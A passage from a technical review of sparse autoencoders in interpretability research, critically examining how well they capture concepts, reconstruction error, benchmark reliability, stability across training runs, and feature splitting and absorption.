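Hu and colleagues next tested whether stable units have clearer meanings. They sampled ten latents from each SAE and up to ten inputs that activate each latent, then found the largest group of those inputs that share a specific meaning. For text, a language model judged the inputs first and a person checked its judgements. People judged the images directly. Across 40 combinations of model, dataset and type of SAE, stability and clarity of meaning had a rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation was also positive within each of the eight combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 0.37 to 0.93. But the 40 points come from only five types of SAE, and some of the correlation may reflect other differences between them, such as how many latents they activate at once.

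They then compared atoms with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts describe the meanings of words using 2,540 basic units of meaning called sememes, such as "capital" or "morning". They trained BiJumpReLU SAEs on every layer of three language models, using about 123,000 English entries from HowNet. For each of the 2,135 sememes with at least two entries, they looked for the atom whose activating entries best matched the sememe's entries. They measured the match with F1, which combines precision (the share of the atom's entries that belong to the sememe) and recall (the share of the sememe's entries that activate the atom).

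Single atoms rarely match a sememe closely. On Gemma 2 2B, the best atom for each sememe had an average precision of 0.69, recall of 0.23 and F1 of 0.31. About one sememe in a hundred had an almost complete match. Hu and colleagues then built combinations by repeatedly adding the atom, from any layer, that raised F1 the most, until no atom raised it further. Recall rose to 0.99 with no loss of precision, and F1 reached 0.81. The other two models gave similar results. Combinations averaged 54 to 62 atoms, depending on the model. In Gemma 2 2B, "Malawi", with eight entries, needed two atoms, and "day", with 761, needed 166.

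The relation between sememes and atoms is many-to-many. A sememe usually spreads over many atoms, and even the best atom for a sememe typically responds to entries that lack that sememe. Some mismatches look like gaps in HowNet. For example, the two atoms for "Malawi" also picked out "Kwacha", the country's currency, which HowNet does not list under that sememe. Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer-grained than human concepts and that the network composes those concepts from atoms.

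The high scores for combinations are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. For each sememe, the search could combine as many as 800 of up to 4,000 candidates, each with at least half of its entries inside the sememe, and keep only those that helped. Joining enough such sets will cover almost any category, and the score is computed on the same entries that guided the search. Hu and colleagues show that F1 does not rise with the number of layers a combination spans, but repeating the search on sememes with shuffled entries would be a more direct test because it would show how much of the 0.81 comes from the search alone.

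The uniqueness theorem makes the decomposition unique once the dictionary is fixed, but a different dictionary might score just as well. And none of these experiments changes an activation and observes what the network does next, so they don't show whether the network uses the units they distinguish. In the running example, the French direction is exactly perpendicular to the computer-code direction, yet the later neuron does not respond to it. A later layer might also respond to a sum of fifty atoms but to none of them separately. Hu and colleagues suggest that edits to a model's knowledge are often incomplete or have side effects because concepts are spread over many atoms. One could test this by changing single atoms and whole combinations and comparing the effects.

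## Measuring how much of the representation a dictionary captures

A dictionary almost never rebuilds a real network's activations exactly, so researchers need to know how much is missing and whether it matters. The common measures are based on the variance of the activations, the network's predictions, or the paths its computation follows. A dictionary can do well on one measure and badly on another.

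### Variance explained

Variance explained compares the squared reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation x̄:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always returning the average activation. The comparison with the average matters when all activations share a large common part. Suppose a layer produces only (10, 1) and (10, −1), equally often. A dictionary that always returns (10, 0) reproduces 99 per cent of the squared length but none of the variance, because it misses the second coordinate, which is the only difference between the two activations.

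The measure weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how later layers use that variation. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Braun and colleagues that the highest-variance direction at one site had no functional effect after the first position in a text. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents for that direction, while a dictionary trained end to end, which takes the network's output into account during training, used two.

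### Loss recovered

Loss recovered measures how well the network predicts when the reconstruction replaces the activation. It places the resulting prediction loss on a scale between the loss after ablating the activation and the loss of the untouched network:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_rebuilt) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.3. If setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 12, the score is 0.97. If replacing the activation with its average gives a loss of only 6, the same dictionary scores 0.90. Researchers have used both kinds of ablation, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. Even with a score of 0.97, the loss of ability can be considerable, because an increase of 0.3 means that the network gives the correct next token about a quarter less probability, on a geometric average. The score also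 averages over a large body of text, so a dictionary could ruin an ability that the text rarely requires and barely change the score.

In 2024 Gurnee found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same size did. This suggested that SAEs drop something that the network is especially sensitive to. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes two follow-up studies that used a more realistic comparison. They moved each activation along the difference between two real activations, and the discrepancy disappeared.

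### Paths that avoid error terms

Neither measure shows how much of a computation the recovered units account for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, studied this with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder replaces a language model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons that process each position in a text separately. Each of the transcoder's latents reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, whereas a latent in a per-layer transcoder contributes only to its own layer.

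When the study's largest cross-layer transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard ones that the original model had completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference exactly, and they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions. They draw a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the activity of its source multiplied by the connection weight, so a latent with activity 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the next latent. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the explanation stops wherever a path leads back to one.

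The replacement score is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that run through latents without an error term. Shi and colleagues cite the report's scores of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders of the same total size. In the cross-layer case, 39 per cent of the weighted influence therefore runs through error terms.

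Most of the 0.24 gap probably comes from shorter paths rather than higher quality. The average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graphs and 3.7 in the per-layer graphs, and each additional step is another chance to meet an error term. A related score, completeness, counts single edges instead of whole paths and differed much less, at 0.80 for the cross-layer graphs and 0.78 for the per-layer graphs. If every step avoided error terms with those probabilities, a path of average length would avoid them with probability 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 in the cross-layer graphs and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 in the per-layer graphs. This rough calculation nearly reproduces the reported scores.

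Shorter paths are a real simplification when several per-layer latents repeat one feature that persists in the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues show an example in which cross-layer latents at the first layer replace a chain of seven such steps. But a sparsity penalty can also favour one latent that writes to many layers over a chain of latents, even where the network computes in stages. The replacement score would then rise while the explanation became less faithful. The score also does not cover why the network moved information between positions, because the attention patterns are frozen.

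In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers have used all of these numbers as estimates of what dictionaries leave unexplained, sometimes calling it "dark matter". The numbers have different denominators, so no one can convert a replacement score of 0.61 into a share of variance.

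### The remainder

The remainder is the activation minus its reconstruction. Engels and colleagues examined it in October 2024, using 329 published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them, and tested the regressions on the rest.

One regression predicted the squared length of the remainder from the activation. It usually explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variation, though less in the first and last few layers. Another predicted the remainder vector and explained between 15 and 72 per cent, with lower values for wider SAEs and SAEs with more active latents. Engels and colleagues summarise this range as about half. Shi and colleagues point out that the percentage is an average over coordinates with different variances, so it is not exactly a share of the remainder's total variance.

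Missing features would produce this pattern. Suppose a dictionary contains the French direction from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8, 0), but not the computer-code direction, (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The remainder is then the code part of each activation, and a linear map can compute it by reading the activation along the code direction. The encoder also introduces errors, for instance when a threshold wrongly removes a weak reading. These errors depend nonlinearly on the activation, so a linear map will mostly fail to predict them.

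Engels and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.5 between the predicted error and the activation. The reconstructions in Gemma Scope are about 10 per cent shorter than the activations, but if the regression were only correcting for this shrinkage, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1.

They then split the remainder into the part the regression predicts and the part it does not, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the predictable part left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the one for the unpredictable part left 59 per cent. Latents from the predictable part also scored about five points higher on automated interpretability. These differences fit the idea that the unpredictable part contains fewer features still to be learned, but they are modest. Each part contributed to the increase in prediction loss roughly in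 proportion to its size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise.

Widening a dictionary mainly shrinks the predictable part of the remainder. When the number of active latents was fixed, the unpredictable part stayed about the same at every width in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, and fell slightly in some other layers. Narrow and wide SAEs reconstruct largely the same tokens badly. Replacing the encoder with a step-by-step search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10 per cent of the total remainder from SAE outputs for the preceding attention and MLP blocks.

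For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token, they fitted a curve to the unexplained share of the variance:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

At a width of 16,384 latents, the second term is 0.125 and the total is about 0.31. Making the dictionary eight times wider, at 131,072 latents, nearly halves the second term to 0.065 but does not change the first, so the total only falls to about 0.25. According to the curve, a total of 0.20 would require about 16 million latents, and no width would bring it below 0.186.

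That floor is a property of the fitted curve, and nobody has proved that the network has one. The curve 0.85 × width^(−0.104) falls toward zero as width grows, yet it also gives 0.31 and 0.25 at the two widths above and stays within 0.005 of the first curve between them. At 16 million latents, it gives 0.15 instead of 0.20. Engels and colleagues had data from more than two widths, which narrows the choice of curves, but whether there is a floor still depends on what happens beyond the widest dictionary anyone has trained.

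There are some reasons to suspect that reconstruction error has a floor. Gao and colleagues had already needed a constant term to fit the error on other models, and they suggested that activations contain an unstructured component similar to noise. In their tests, doubling the dictionary's width reduced the error by about 16 per cent on activations from GPT-2 small but by less than 3 per cent on pure Gaussian noise. Engels and colleagues found that the unpredictable part of the error hardly changes with width, which is also consistent with a floor. Curved features are another possible source of error, because a dictionary of straight directions can only approximate them piece by piece.

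Still, the fit covers one layer of one model and one type of SAE at one level of sparsity. Shi and colleagues (2026) add that the known lower bounds on interference between overlapping features don't imply the floor, because those bounds concern linear readouts and an SAE is nonlinear. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the best SAEs from Hu and colleagues (2026) left only about 3 per cent of the variance unexplained. This shows that 0.186 is not a general constant, but it doesn't refute the floor for Gemma 2 9B, because Hu and colleagues trained and scored their SAEs on the same kind of text.

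### A small component with a large effect

Even a complete account of the missing variance would not show how much that variance matters. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives a striking example, mainly from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They first measured how a small change to the activation at one layer changes the final layer's activation, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the table of these rates of change, called a Jacobian, over positions and a thousand prompts, then multiplied the average by the matrix that converts final activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The result, the Jacobian lens, has one vector per token. The dot product of an activation with the vector for "soccer" estimates how strongly that activation disposes the model to say "soccer", now or later in the text.

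Gurnee and colleagues obtained a vector for each concept by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then found the combination of 16 lens vectors, with non-negative strengths, closest to the concept vector. This lens component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance.

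In the main test, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. While the model was running, they swapped the chosen item for another from the same category, for example rugby for soccer. The swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

| What they exchanged | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two items | 88% |
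| The lens components of the two concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the two concept vectors | 5% |

Also holding the relevant lens readings fixed throughout the network reduced the 5 per cent to zero. The rest of the concept vector evidently worked by changing those readings downstream.

A dictionary that reconstructed everything in a concept vector except the lens component would explain about 93 per cent of the vector's variance but lose most of what allows the model to name the concept. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether real SAEs do this.

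The experiment limits the comparison in two ways. All the changes had the same length, although a component with 6.5 per cent of the variance is naturally about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The swaps therefore compare the two parts at equal strength and do not measure how much each contributes in ordinary use. The lens vectors are also defined by their effect on the model's output, so it is not surprising that they control its stated answer. The model could still parse text and write fluently with its lens components suppressed, so the components with the other 93 per cent of the variance clearly support these abilities.

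### Networks with known features

The most direct way to check a dictionary is to train it on a network whose features are known. Karvonen and colleagues did this in 2024 with transformers that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. Such a model needs to track the board to predict legal moves, and the rules determine exactly what is on each square.

Shi and colleagues report two scores from the chess experiments, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage measures how well single latents, each with a suitable threshold, classify board properties. For board reconstruction, they selected latents that were at least 95 per cent precise for some property on training games, then used those latents to predict the board in new games.

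| Source of the readings | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs had clearly picked up what the model learned, but they recovered less of it than the probes did. Their scores could also be too high. At the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, the board reconstruction score was still 0.52. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, which a latent can predict without tracking the game. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent check in benchmarks for ordinary language models.

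With board games, researchers have a list of properties but don't know the model's own feature directions, whereas with synthetic data they know both. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. In its simplest version, every feature was equally common, and three of the four kinds of SAE missed almost all of the directions despite explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit on active latents allowed fewer alternative solutions.

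When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance. The TopK SAE now recovered 43 per cent of the directions, and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all for the most frequent features. If language models behave similarly, much of what SAEs miss would be rare features.

A rough calculation shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if its vectors are not the true features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.36 with it, which accounts for 13 per cent of the activation's squared length. If each of 20 steps removed 13 per cent of the remaining squared length, only about 6 per cent would be left. A dictionary of this size can therefore approximate almost any activation with 20 of its vectors.

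### Near-random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues next tested how much an SAE's scores on a real model depend on training the dictionary. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. They froze the dictionary vectors at their random starting values in one version and the encoder at its random starting values in another. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each dictionary vector could move only as long as its cosine with its random starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

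The best restricted versions came close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. On automated interpretability, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. One language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. On sparse probing, which measures how well one or a few latents can identify a named concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. On RAVEL, which tests editing one fact about an entity without changing others, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

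Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features, and they present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. For reconstruction and interpretability, though, the close match depends on the soft-frozen version, which is less random than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that value. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can align a soft-frozen vector with a feature far better than chance. The encoder is also trained without constraint.

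Results were more mixed when the dictionary was fully frozen. Variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one type of SAE, and editing scores for another fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. At one setting, single-latent probing scored 0.70, level with the trained SAE. This is the clearest evidence that a dictionary can score well on a test just because it is large, since a few of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by luck.

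### An audit of the benchmarks

Most comparisons between types of SAE use SAEBench, a public collection of tests that includes the three above. Chanin (2026) audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, including two that Korznikov and colleagues did not use. In spurious correlation removal, the researcher trains a classifier on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male, then ablates the latents most associated with the irrelevant property to see how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, the researcher ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks that related classifiers still work.

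Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The spread of these scores gives the smallest difference between two single scores that one can trust at the 95 per cent level.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
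| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score. By contrast, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 on automated interpretability is probably more than noise, although Korznikov and colleagues used a different set-up. Training the dictionary seems to help on that test, but only slightly.

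Chanin then scored SAEs throughout training. When the test ablated 500 latents, scores for both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin also trained four variants of one architecture with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, the best-scoring variant was different for each seed. Many published improvements to SAEs are small changes of this kind, so if a paper reports only one run per variant, the differences it finds may be due to the seed.

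Chanin compared SAE benchmark scores with ground truth on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, some of them arranged in hierarchies. The comparison included 35 trained SAEs with 4,096 latents each and an ideal dictionary with the true directions and exact strengths of the 4,096 most frequent features. On spurious correlation removal, at the standard setting of 10 latents, the ideal dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation scores had a rank correlation of −0.03 with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores had correlations of up to 0.87, but on single features almost every SAE reached 99 per cent accuracy, so the test could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones.

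Chanin recommends dropping the two failed measures and considers the 113-dataset version of sparse probing the most reliable. The synthetic data could not test automated interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model. RAVEL's disentanglement score is very repeatable, yet Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs matched trained ones on it, so a measure can be repeatable without showing whether the dictionary contains the right features.

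### A test on a known circuit

One causal test does separate trained dictionaries from random ones. The test, from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), uses a task that earlier researchers had analysed in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues used labelled prompts to build a supervised dictionary for these attributes as a standard of comparison.

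The reconstruction was first tested as a whole. If it is sufficient, the model should still do the task when the reconstruction replaces the activation. If it is necessary, the model should fail when the activation is replaced by the remainder (the activation minus its reconstruction) plus an average reconstruction. The second test identifies dictionaries that reconstruct well but leave a usable copy of the information in the remainder.

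They then tested control by changing one attribute of a prompt, such as the name "Mary". Using a second prompt that differed only in that attribute, they removed a few latents from the first prompt's activation and added a few from the second's, then compared the result with replacing the first activation entirely with the second. The edit could use different latents for each prompt and did not depend on anyone's interpretation of them. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts needed fewer changes than SAEs trained on general web text, but both did worse than the supervised dictionary. The task-trained SAEs also tended to learn only the larger of two relevant attributes, even when it was only slightly larger.

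Shi and colleagues report that, in a 2025 version of this work, a dictionary frozen at its random starting values performed markedly worse than trained ones. The limit on the number of edits may explain why this test distinguishes trained dictionaries from random ones when RAVEL does not. RAVEL learns a mask that can transfer many latents at once, and Makelov and colleagues note that editing becomes trivial when one may change many features, even random ones. A random dictionary can reproduce a change by combining many vectors, but it is unlikely to contain a single vector that produces the change alone. The evidence so far comes from one small model and one sentence template.

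### Dictionaries against simple probes

A researcher who only wants to detect a particular property can train a linear probe on labelled examples instead of using an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two in 2025 under four conditions where SAEs might have had an advantage: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. In all four, classifiers built on SAE latents did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations, though they did better on some datasets. Adding the SAE classifiers to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results.

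An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain more information about a property than the activation does. They may contain less, because some of the information may be left in the remainder, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Latents could help only by making a property easier to learn from limited data, and in these tests they usually did not.

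Wu and colleagues compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model's output. They found that SAEs were not competitive with simple methods such as prompting and taking the difference between average activations with and without a concept. A Google DeepMind team reached a similar result on a safety-related probing task in 2025 and announced that it was deprioritizing SAE research.

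A probe, however, requires someone to name the property and label examples of it first. An SAE needs no labels, so its latents can point to properties that nobody thought to look for. A researcher can then label examples of such a property and train a probe, which will usually detect it better than the latent does.

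## Checking whether the units are unique and basic

A dictionary could rebuild every activation exactly and still divide the activations in an arbitrary way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, meaning that no other set does equally well; complete, meaning that it contains every feature; and atomic, meaning that none of its units divides into smaller ones. Earlier researchers had conjectured that a wide enough SAE would find such a set.

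### Adding latents from a wider dictionary

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. They then copied single latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measured the reconstruction error, a procedure they call stitching. The error falls if the latent supplies something the narrower SAE lacks, and rises if the narrower SAE already has a similar latent, because both latents then add the same contribution. In the running example, a second copy of the French latent would add another 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and raise the squared error from 0 to 9.

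The cosine between the copied vector and its nearest neighbour in the narrower dictionary largely predicted whether adding the latent would help. Below 0.7 it usually did, and Leask and colleagues call such latents novel. Latents above 0.7 had to replace their counterparts instead. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel relative to the SAE with 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure" and has a cosine of only about 0.3 with the closest vectors in the narrower dictionary.

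Adding all the novel latents reduced the error by almost 10 per cent. The wider SAE's error is about 18 per cent lower than the narrower one's, so novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. The narrower SAE was therefore incomplete, and reconstruction was still improving at the largest width. The exact number of novel latents matters less, because it depends on where the threshold is set in a continuous range of cosines. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, Leask and colleagues had to set it at 0.4.

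### Breaking latents into parts

Some latents in the wider SAEs resembled several latents in a narrower one, as if the wider SAEs had combined them. To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one SAE instead of on activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, rebuilt each vector from about four of them, and explained 55 per cent of the variance.

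The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Leask and colleagues also gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. Wide SAEs therefore seem to contain many latents that combine units narrow SAEs find separately.

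Training favours such combinations because they can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along perpendicular directions, all at strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each colour and each shape needs six latents and uses two of them for a blue square, for a penalty of 2. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each pairing of colour and shape. Its "blue square" vector has length 1, so that latent alone can reconstruct the activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41.

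These results leave open which units the network itself uses. As Shi and colleagues point out, the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights without testing activations or interventions. The structure it finds is not due to chance, because four vectors picked from 2,304 random ones would capture only about 6 per cent of a random vector in 768 dimensions. But a component that many vectors share may not be a separate unit. The directions for Einstein and other physicists could overlap because later layers treat those names alike, even if the network never processes "scientist" separately. Researchers could test this by changing only the scientist component of an activation about Einstein and checking whether later layers respond to that change independently of the rest. Leask and colleagues did not run such a test and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

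### Agreement between training runs

If the units are unique, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values should find the same ones. Identifiability theorems guarantee this only under conditions that real SAEs do not meet, such as near-zero reconstruction error, so researchers have measured the agreement directly. Leask and colleagues found a counterpart in the second run for 94 per cent of latents, but Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found one for only 30 per cent in their largest model.

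| Study | Network and site | Type of SAE | Latents | Latents with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream | ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 3,072 | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | TopK | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | TopK | about 131,000 | 30% |

The difference in rules for matching latents explains little of the gap. Leask and colleagues counted a latent as matched if any decoder vector in the other SAE had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a pair only if both pairings agreed and both cosines exceeded 0.7. But the shared fraction hardly changed when they switched to nearest neighbours.

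Dictionary width explains more of the difference. On Pythia-160M, agreement fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents. It also fell when they allowed more latents to be active at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs. The larger model may also contribute, but nobody has changed one factor at a time between the two set-ups, so we don't know how much of the 64-point difference each factor causes.

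Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity with 87 per cent accuracy. Its cosine similarity to the latent paired with it in the other run was 0.10. Even with nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

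*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each latent reappears across 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, all trained on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About half were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it was still about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens.

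Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones and respond more to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Masking them did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than masking stable latents, even when four times as many were masked to compensate for their less frequent firing. ReLU SAEs were more reproducible than TopK SAEs in this study as well, with 0.3 per cent of latents unstable at a similar sparsity, but they explained 83 per cent of the variance against 89 for TopK. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, possibly because the studies differed in how they treated latents that never activate.

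Single unstable latents rarely recur, but the subspace that best fitted the unstable vectors of one run also fitted those of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane can be divided into directions in many ways. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent has this origin. The subspace in GPT-2 is also much less specific than a plane. It has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of the squared length of an average vector.

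Agreement between runs can also result from a shared starting point. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed to remedy seed dependence, restrict each dictionary vector to a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters of activations. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noticed that the runs in the original comparison started from identical dictionaries, so the distance between them was zero before training began. They distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs with different starting points converge.

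Brzozowski and Chung then trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M from random starting dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the average distance (one minus the cosine) from a vector to its nearest neighbour in the other run had fallen from 0.88 to 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. An ordinary TopK SAE that started from the cluster centres also agreed better across runs and reconstructed its inputs better than the archetypal SAE. These tests cover one layer of one language model and one class of images, at the original settings. Results from Gemma Scope need similar caution because its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed, which probably inflates the agreement that other researchers have reported between its layers.

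### Why training splits, absorbs and merges features

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training objective. A perfect optimiser would remove that problem but could still return the wrong units, because the objective does not always favour the true features.

Makelov and colleagues built an example in which the right number of latents is two, because the activations come equally often from two round Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents, which correspond to nothing in the data, had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two. Shi and colleagues report that this held for every penalty weight they tested up to about 7. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so overfitting cannot be the cause. The likely reason is that two latents can reproduce the cluster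 centres but almost none of the scatter around them, whereas a thousand can approximate part of it.

This is called splitting, and it can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for words starting with capital "L" and lowercase "l" in a Gemma Scope SAE, which a reader can easily recombine. The splitting that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is harder to interpret. Their SAEs divided one two-valued attribute, the order of two names in a sentence, among at least ten latents, each of which fired on a small group of prompts with no obvious common meaning.

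Absorption is harder to notice. It arises when one feature, the child, occurs only with another, the parent. The token "short" starts with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S". Let *s* and *t* be perpendicular directions of length one for the parent and the child. Suppose 20 per cent of inputs have only the parent, with activation *s*, 10 per cent have both, with activation *s* + *t*, and the remaining 70 per cent have neither.

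A dictionary with one latent for *s* and another for *t* reconstructs every activation exactly, and so does an absorbing dictionary. In the absorbing dictionary, the first latent reads the activation along *s* − *t* and writes *s*, while the second reads along *t* and writes *s* + *t*. On "short", the first latent reads (*s* − *t*)·(*s* + *t*) = 1 − 1 = 0, so it does not activate. The second reads 1 and writes the whole activation by itself.

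| Input | Probability | Strengths with separate latents | Strengths with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.7 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Starts with S, but not "short" | 0.2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Average penalty | | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 |

The penalty falls by a quarter while the reconstruction stays perfect. Partial absorption also lowers the penalty. If the first latent reads along *s* − δ*t* and the second writes *t* + δ*s*, the average penalty is 0.1 × (2 − δ) + 0.2, which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1. In the derivation by Chanin and colleagues, the vector *s* + *t* keeps its length of √2. If its length is fixed at one, as in most SAEs, the second latent needs a strength of √2 and the penalty is 0.34, which is still below the 0.4 without absorption.

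This shows that absorption does better than separate latents, but not that training will produce it. In a small experiment with four perpendicular features, Chanin and colleagues' SAEs did learn absorption. When the parent feature's strength varied from input to input, absorption was partial. With the child feature present, the parent's latent activated at only about 0.2 when the parent was at its usual strength of 1, and did not activate when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75.

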